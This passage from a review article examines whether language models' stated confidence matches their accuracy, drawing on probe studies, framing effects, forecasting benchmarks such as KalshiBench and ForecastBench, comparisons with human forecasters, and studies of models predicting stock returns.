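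The advantage was very small in absolute terms. The results imply that on these factual questions, the best AUROC achievable from a model's own activity, averaged over its layers, was roughly 0.50 to 0.57. Confidence may therefore contain information specific to the model, at least about facts, but far too little for a user to judge reliably which of two models to trust. None of these tests covered share prices or medical prognosis.

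### How a model produces its stated confidence

Researchers can also trace how a model produces its stated confidence. A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, changed these activations in Gemma 3 27B to test whether the model computes its confidence when asked for it or earlier, while answering.

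They focused on the line break straight after the answer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so at the line break the model hasn't yet read the request for a confidence rating. If changing the activations there changes the rating, the model must have already begun to evaluate its answer. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They added a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to the activations at the line break, and the confidence the model later stated went up. A low-confidence pattern brought it down. The same changes one token later had no effect.
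- They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had been less confident. Its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in front of it were the same.
- They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. When they instead stopped it from looking back at the line break, about 21% changed.

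The model therefore computes most of its confidence while answering and states it later. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence merely reflects how probable the words of the answer were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than these probabilities, but it was no more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token probability. They did not test whether the evaluation was specific to Gemma, so it could still be an estimate of how hard the question is for any model.

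*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can explain, then compares how well the rest predicts correct answers with how well it predicts whether the model will later decline to answer. As the title indicates, stated confidence is more closely related to the model's commitment to its answer than to the answer's correctness.

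That commitment doesn't extend to every decision. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and then had them bet at the market's odds. In every condition, each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time. Seeing the market's odds may have changed some models' views, but the prompt told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

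### Internal signals that the stated number leaves out

Probes often predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while the best probe reached 0.837.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tried to explain this gap in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy by having it answer every question 50 times. They used one probe to predict that accuracy from the model's activations and another to predict the confidence it would state. In one Qwen model, the first probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

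Each of these probes computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have a good internal estimate of their accuracy but don't use it when stating their confidence.

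A right angle between two probes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can also give nearly the same estimates, as when one estimates a person's height from only their left shoe size and the other from only their right. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for accuracy with sets of ten for confidence, and found them about as far apart as random sets.

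Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in a model's average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two differences were somewhat aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar believe that reasoning disrupts the model's confidence. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so being asked to do both tasks may have been enough to cause the change.

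Adjusting the models' stated confidence to match the accuracy probe greatly improved calibration. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 35 percentage points to 3 for Mistral, from 15 to 4 for Llama and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. The activations therefore contain useful information, but the researchers needed an answer key to train the probe. The probe may also have learned mainly which questions are hard, since Ashuach and colleagues could predict a model's success in mathematics just as well from another model's activations.

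The closest test to a low-feedback domain was less encouraging. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast news events. The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093, but it was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758.

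The model's developers had already trained it on forecasting questions with known outcomes, which may have taught it to use most of the information it had. A probe may also have less to find in forecasts than in trivia answers, because a forecast can fail for reasons that didn't exist when the model made it. Either way, the probe mainly corrected the size of the numbers, and it needed resolved forecasts to do so. For two other models, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on forecasts for 3,945 resolved questions.

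### What moves the number while skill stays the same

The scale a user offers can change how informative stated confidence is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 about two thirds of the time, and 79% of the answers it rated that way were right.

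Dai and Wang found that confidence ratings from 0 to 20 worked better than ratings from 0 to 100 for every model, while accuracy remained stable. They used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, corrected for skill. On the shorter scale, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. The ratio is hard to interpret here because they calculated both meta-d′ and d′ from the confidence ratings, whereas d′ should come from the answers themselves. But meta-d′ alone also improved for both models.

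Changing the scale to run from 60 to 100 caused a different problem. The models still gave mostly high numbers instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. On this scale, 90 is three quarters of the way up, so a user who converted it to a percentage would get 75%. But the model might have said 90 on the ordinary scale too, where it would mean 90%.

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

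| Measure of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers | 27 points | 22 points |
| Probability the model gave to "true" | 16 points | 8 points |

The researchers did this with all four options for each question, so the models hadn't chosen most of the answers presented as theirs. Only one option could be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. For the open models, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared to be their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

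Calibration improved when a model's answer was presented as the user's, but mostly because confidence fell in general. One might have expected confidence to rise, since models often agree too readily with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right. A slight difference in wording may also have contributed, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". With both prompts, the models often gave similar confidence to right and wrong answers.

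### Fields in which nobody has scored the model

On trivia, a general sense of difficulty is a fairly useful guide, because questions that look hard often are. Nobody has checked whether this holds in a field without outcomes. Moran and Whiting suggest that on contentious questions, models judge difficulty by surface features such as length, vocabulary and apparent complexity. "Will this share be worth more in a year?" is short and plain, while a question about the gap between two bond yields looks technical, but that difference doesn't indicate which is easier to predict.

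Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. If five models each give a 75% chance that a share will rise, but all judge difficulty in the same way, their agreement may add little to a single model's estimate. Choosing the most confident model wouldn't help either. Among models of similar accuracy, the more confident one had no advantage unless it could work out the answer before replying.

A record of results would help, even if it came partly from other models. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model on the graded answers of eight models, and it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when it was trained on Llama's record alone. It did less well on a new set of questions, but became well calibrated there once they adjusted it using 5% of the new data, or about 700 graded answers. An investor who collected one outcome a week would need more than 13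 years to gather that many.

Without outcomes, a user can still test whether the number is stable. They can ask for it on two different scales, present the forecast as someone else's, or ask separately for the chances that a share will rise and that it won't. If a model's confidence drops from 75% to 57% when the user presents the forecast as someone else's, that confidence is a poor basis for a bet that needs a 60% chance of success to break even. A stable number could still be wrong. The user can also show the forecasts to a different model and ask how likely each is to be correct. If the two models' numbers closely match, they probably describe the questions and provide little evidence that the first model is good at answering them.

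## Records of forecasts about real events

Researchers can test a model's forecasts of elections, company announcements or inflation figures by asking it for the probability of each event and computing a Brier score once the outcomes are known, often within a few weeks. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as professional human forecasters on such questions, but those systems add web searches, averaging and corrections to a model's own estimates. Models that simply state a probability have usually been overconfident.

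### Why the outcomes must be new

A fair test needs questions whose outcomes became known after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. On older questions, the model may remember what happened. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates, and past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

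Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date does not keep its training data about them out of its forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, as it had in about half of past quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. At most eight such quarters had ended when the paper appeared, so the 40% is rough, but a model that could really predict 98% of quarters would almost never score that low.

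Hiding names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising what a text is about either. The researchers removed every name, number, place and date from the transcript of a company's conference call with investors, then gave it to GPT-4o. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the quarter as the first of 2018. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

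A poor score on old questions is weak evidence of poor skill, because a model told to ignore what it has learned might be imitating a less informed forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that if a model remembers a period, its forecasts about that period can't be used to distinguish skill from memory.

Web searches can also reveal the outcome, since a model may find an article published or edited after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that the comparison used questions that had already resolved, and that 1.65% of the system's search results leaked information. A live trial had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

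Resolved questions can still help developers improve a system. According to the review, developers trained Foresight-32B on such questions, and it later ranked first for sports on Prophet Arena, a live forecasting leaderboard.

### Five models on 300 questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real events. The test, called KalshiBench, covered subjects including sports, politics, entertainment and company news. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs. Each model received the question, its description and an instruction to be well calibrated.

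Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 and an ECE of 0.120. Always giving the base rate, a 40% chance of "yes", would have scored 0.241. The other four models appeared to do far worse, with Brier scores from 0.339 to 0.433 and ECEs from 0.284 to 0.395. Answering 50% every time would have given them a better Brier score, 0.25.

Much of that difference seems to come from models misreading the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was apparently stating its confidence in its own answer. When it wrote "no" and then "95", it probably meant that the event was very unlikely, but the scoring treated this as a 95% chance that the event would happen. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen made the same mistake on many questions. Claude rarely did, so its scores are mostly unaffected.

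The table uses measures that this mistake hardly affects, because they treat a 5 and a 95 as equally confident.

| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
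| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so the models had only a little skill. All five were overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

Nel concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly on the grounds that GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE. That figure is unreliable, but the three models Nel lists as using extended reasoning (Kimi, GPT-5.2 and Qwen) are still the most overconfident in the table. As in the LifeEval comparison, other differences between the models could explain this.

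Claude's probabilities were poorly calibrated because they were too extreme, but the events it considered likelier did happen more often. Events it gave less than a 10% chance happened 19% of the time. Those it gave more than a 90% chance happened 70% of the time, although there were only 20 questions in that group. The published results imply an AUROC of about 0.69 for separating events that happened from those that didn't.

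Better calibration would have made Claude's forecasts considerably more useful. Sorting them into ten bins and replacing each forecast with the actual frequency in its bin would have lowered the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.207. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the correction is tested on the same outcomes used to make it. Even so, miscalibration appears to have eliminated more than half of the advantage Claude could have had over the base rate.

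### Newer models and the base rate

Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran a larger test in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another betting site. They gave six models only the text of each question. The table shows the models' scores on questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, about half of the total.

| Model | Training data ends | Brier score | Score for the base rate |
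|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | 0.216 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by 11% to 15%. The larger Qwen model did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller one did worse. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

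Li and colleagues call these questions "post-cutoff", but three of the Claude models have training data that extends past June 30, 2025, and that data may include some of the outcomes. Opus 4.1 is the only Claude model whose training data ends earlier, and it had the best score, so memorized outcomes probably don't explain the advantage over the base rate.

The six models' errors were also more similar on these questions than on ones that resolved before 2025, and their average correlation was 0.62, up from 0.42. Here too, agreement between models may therefore add little evidence that a forecast is right.

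Neither test gave the models any recent news. A person who had read no news for several months would also struggle to predict next week's events, so these results understate how well a model can forecast with up-to-date information.

### Fair and unfair comparisons with people

Brier scores can be compared fairly only if the forecasters answered the same questions. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events can score about 0.05 by always answering 5% on a list where 5% of the events happen. If half of the events happen, the same forecaster's best constant answer scores 0.25.

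*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, each accompanied by summaries of 30 related news articles. Outcomes came an average of 38 days after the forecasts. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the main set of 334 questions, 0.135. It scored about the same, 0.138, on the other 130, for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened. The similar scores suggest that articles written after the event did not inflate the main result.

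Lu concludes that the best models have overtaken the human crowd. However, the crowd scores, 0.149 and 0.121, come from two earlier studies with different questions, and o3 beats only one of the two scores.

Lu also reports that expert forecasters are far ahead, but compares the median of their squared errors, 0.0225, with o3's mean, 0.135. The experts' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, though it covers only the 157 questions they answered.

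The median squared error can be low even when a few forecasts are very bad. Suppose someone always gives an 85% chance to the outcome they think is more likely, and is right 81% of the time. The squared error is 0.0225 for each correct forecast and 0.7225 for each wrong one, so the median is 0.0225 but the mean is 0.156.

Lu found that most models were fairly well calibrated on events they rated very unlikely, but overconfident on events they rated likely. Of the events Qwen3-32B rated nearly certain, about half happened.

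Metaculus provides a fairer comparison because it asks professional forecasters some of the same new questions it asks the bots that compete on its site. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of top bots scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
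|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots had almost caught up by 2026. The summer result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, because its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

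AI systems have done well against the wider public too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems.

### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a large ongoing test, is harder to interpret. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions" from betting and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

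The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and that the latest systems have answered different questions. For market questions, ForecastBench therefore compares each forecaster with the market price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compares how much superforecasters and Cassi's system each beat the market. On the 57 market questions that have resolved from the 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, a margin of 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions (0.006 to 0.040). These intervals overlap too much to show which is better.

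Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human results they are compared with date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

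Market questions also test self-assessment, because ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price. A model that correctly rated its own forecasting below the market's could copy that price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus calculates that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts less accurate on average.

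Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the market price. This could be a form of overconfidence, though some of those systems may not have used the price at all. Others do little more than copy it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. A model that copies the price is about as well calibrated as the market, even if it can't judge the events itself.

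The leading systems also do much more than ask a model for a probability. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. Many developers then apply Platt scaling, which adjusts every forecast with the same formula, fitted to past outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A good record for such a system is therefore weak evidence that its underlying model's stated confidence is accurate.

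The difference may not last. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Confidence in a forecast

If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, a user might ask how sure it is of the 60%. The model could have detailed knowledge of how each legislator will vote, or almost no information. The difference affects whether to look for more information and how far to revise the forecast when some arrives. It doesn't affect a single bet at fixed odds, which wins 60% of the time in either case if the forecast is right on average.

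Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, represent this second kind of uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Its mean, α/(α + β), serves as the forecast, and its variance shows how uncertain that forecast is:

αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1)).

A forecast with α = 30 and β = 20 has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 7 points, while one with α = 3 and β = 2 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 20 points. If each forecaster then sees one closely comparable bill pass, which adds 1 to α, the first forecast rises to 61% and the second to 67%.

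A model can't learn which curve is right from one outcome per question, because the two forecasts score equally whether or not the bill passes. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, which they call a calibrator, on human forecasts as well as outcomes. It learned to produce a wider curve where people disagreed or a betting price moved a lot. The calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast as input and produces its own curve. The table shows how it changed Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved after the cutoffs.

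| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated probability | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Average of three stated probabilities | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.100 |
| Stated probability after Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Stated probability after the calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling removed two thirds of the calibration error but left AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. The calibrator improved both, though AUROC rose only slightly. A version of the calibrator given only the question, without Claude's forecast, had a Brier score of 0.140, better than Claude's 0.146, but its AUROC was much lower, at 0.650. Claude was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its calibration was poor enough to make its Brier score worse.

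The human crowd performed far better, but it had more information. For Polymarket questions, the human forecasts came from prices recorded between a question's opening and its close, and traders may have learned a great deal about the outcome by the close.

Dai and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each forecast, then checked whether the less confident forecasts had larger errors. Stated confidence did not reliably predict the size of the errors. How much the answers varied when a model made the same forecast several times was a better predictor, except among the most uncertain forecasts. The width of the calibrator's curve tracked the errors most closely.

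Some of the calibrator's success may come from the forecast probabilities alone. A well-calibrated forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a forecast of 95%. If α + β stays the same, the variance of a Beta distribution is also larger when its mean is near 50%, so the width of the curve may partly reflect the forecast probability. A stricter test would compare forecasts with the same probability but different widths.

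The calibrator also did well on a new set of 3,208 questions from Kalshi, but Platt scaling did not. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling fitted to the earlier questions raised ECE on the new ones from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A correction that works on one set of questions can therefore worsen calibration on another, and nobody would notice in a field where outcomes are unavailable.

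### Forecasts whose outcomes have not arrived

There is very little evidence on whether models' calibration gets worse as they forecast further ahead. The KalshiBench questions all resolved within 46 days of one another, and Lu's took 38 days to resolve on average. Li and colleagues did not separate their results by how far away the event was. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that most of the questions with known outcomes were short-range.

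Some studies measure how outdated training data affects a model's performance. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data became outdated. These studies don't measure long-range forecasting skill, since a model with recent news might still be poor at forecasting five years ahead.

Even for people, there are few records of long-range forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluated forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, it could score only 38 near-term questions. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on them.

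Researchers can find some errors before outcomes are known by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. The probability that an event happens by 2030 can't exceed the probability that it happens by 2035. If a model gives 30% for 2030 and 25% for 2035, at least one number is wrong, and the two errors add up to at least five percentage points.

A trader could exploit the mistake. She sells the model a contract that pays $1 if the event happens by 2030, for 30 cents, and buys one from it that pays $1 if the event happens by 2035, for 25 cents. She keeps the 5-cent difference. If the event happens by 2030, the two payments cancel out. If it happens between 2030 and 2035, she gains another dollar, and if it happens later or never, neither contract pays.

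Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used checks like this in 2023 and found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. Paleka and colleagues later measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn by exploiting it. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

Another check is whether probabilities add up to 100% when they should, as with the chances that an event will and won't happen, or that inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. De Neufville writes that AI forecasting systems now follow this rule, which earlier ones often broke. In KalshiBench, asking GPT-5.2 for the chances of both "yes" and "no" would have shown what its numbers meant.

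Passing these checks shows only that a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. A model that gives 1% for 2030 and 2% for 2035 passes, and so does one that gives 60% and 80%, although they can't both be right. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the date check and the check on opposites. A developer could replace 30% and 25% with 27.5% for both dates, which would remove the inconsistency without adding knowledge of the event. The link between consistency and Brier scores was found on questions with known outcomes, so it may be weaker for distant events.

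Good results on ordinary questions may also not carry over to the conditional questions that matter most for long-range decisions, such as how likely a recession is if a government raises a tax. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because we can observe the outcome of only the policy the government chooses (the selective labels problem).

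Forecasts of AI progress may also be unreliable. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One such surprise is compatible with good calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but underestimating progress every year is not.

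The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to make up for the lack of outcomes by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same position, count how often an event happens, then change one decision and count again. This gives them a close estimate of the true probability, much as the actuarial tables in LifeEval do. Alexander suggests that the game could show how much worse a model is at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, even though the real world is harder to predict.

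## Studies of financial prediction

Testing whether a model's confidence matches its skill is especially hard with share prices, because they already reflect most public information. Any real forecasting advantage is therefore small and hard to distinguish from luck.

The shares studied in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) had an average monthly return of a little over 1%. The middle 80% of a share's past monthly returns spanned about 25 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. If a model picked one share a month and beat the average share by an average of one point, which would be an exceptional record, its advantage would take about 31 years to reach two standard errors.

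### Forecasts from past returns

Chen and colleagues entered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by expected performance over the following week. The model received only each share's returns over the previous 12 weeks, without names, which limited its ability to use memorized prices. It ranked the shares and stated its confidence in the ranking.

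GPT-4o mostly favoured the shares that had just risen. It gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, while the human participants gave it about three times as much. The shares tended to reverse slightly after a rise or fall, so the model's rankings pointed in the wrong direction on average. The pattern was the same in simulated contests from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

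The model's average confidence in its rankings was 73%, and adjusting the forecasts for confidence did not make them more accurate. Nobody can score the 73% for calibration, because the prompt did not define a correct ranking. Putting all ten shares in the right order is almost impossible, since there are 3.6 million possible orders, but a coin toss puts any two shares in the right order half the time.

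GPT-4o could describe this mistake in general terms. When asked which biases affect investors who predict from past returns, it listed extrapolation and overconfidence, among others. But when Chen and colleagues told it to avoid human biases in forecasting the whole US market, its forecasts changed little. Giving it a summary of research on extrapolation reduced the weight it put on the latest month by about 30%. A model can therefore learn from its training text that a forecasting method is poor and still use it.

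The researchers also created artificial series of market returns, some of which tended to reverse from month to month and others to persist. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month was 5.9 for the series with the strongest reversals and 6.6 for the most persistent one. A forecaster that learned from the data would have expected returns to reverse in the first series and persist in the second.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview made forecasts for the whole market similar to GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.74. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that bias in forecasts varied with a model's size and how far ahead it was forecasting. They showed models charts of artificial series and asked for the next values. GPT-4o and two small models expected recent values to persist more than they did. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini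 1.5 Pro were nearly unbiased one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. All of these models are now old.

### How often 80% intervals contain the outcome

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for one unnamed share at a time and asked it to forecast the next month's return. The model gave an expected return and the low and high ends of an 80% interval, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low end and the same chance that it would exceed the high end. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), reported the same test on a larger sample.

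| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 10,000 | 485 |
| Average expected return | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Average past return in the data shown | 1.4% | 1.38% |
| Average actual return in the next month | 1.15% | 1.12% |
| Actual returns inside GPT-4o's interval | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Actual returns inside an interval from past percentiles | 79.0% | 78.0% |

The 2024 version described the model as better than humans at judging risk, and the model's 80% intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes. In the later version, the intervals are clearly too narrow. The researchers had reduced the sample so they could afford to test more variations of the prompt. Intervals taken directly from past percentiles did almost as well in the smaller sample as in the larger one, so unusual months explain little of the drop in coverage. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests. Chance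 may also have contributed, because the smaller sample covers only 50 months and shares tend to rise and fall together.

In the later version, GPT-4o's intervals were 21.1 points wide on average, compared with 24.8 for intervals based on past percentiles. If returns followed a bell curve, making an 80% interval 15% narrower would reduce its coverage to about 72%, so this could explain most of the shortfall. The model also underestimated how often shares make very large gains. Actual returns were above its high figure 19.3% of the time and below its low figure 11.4% of the time, when each should have been 10%.

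GPT-4o's forecasts of ordinary returns were too optimistic, however, and fewer than 1% were negative. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its forecasts averaged 4.11%. At that rate, $1 would grow to about $126 in a decade, compared with about $5 at the historical average. Forecasts were also 1.76 percentage points a month higher when the model was given a chart of returns than when it was given a chart of prices for the same share. That gap is larger than the average monthly return.

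Company executives did much worse on a similar task. In a survey of chief financial officers by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, only 36% of market returns fell inside the executives' 80% intervals. But the executives forecast the whole market, while GPT-4o forecast single shares from a list of past returns. Another study that Chen and colleagues cite found that people also do better when they have historical data. Executives surveyed at the same time are also all predicting the same return, so a single crash can make most of them wrong.

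Even perfect coverage would not show that a model can pick shares. Suppose monthly returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a forecaster gives the interval from −11.8% to 13.8% for every share. That interval will contain 80% of returns but give an investor no reason to prefer one share to another. If the forecaster wrongly expects an average of 2% and moves the interval up by a point, coverage falls only to 79.8%. Coverage mainly tests whether a forecaster knows how much prices move, which past returns show fairly well, and barely tests whether it knows which way they will go.

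### A quiz about investing

Bini and colleagues tested self-assessment more directly. They gave models ten multiple-choice questions from an investing quiz, such as what selling short means, then asked them to estimate how many they had answered correctly. Each model took the quiz 100 times. The researchers classed the estimates from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as rational every time, while Llama 3 70B always overestimated its score.

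This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. A model that answers all ten questions correctly can't overestimate its score, so a model could pass by knowing a lot about investing and always predicting a perfect score. The 100 attempts also used the same ten questions.

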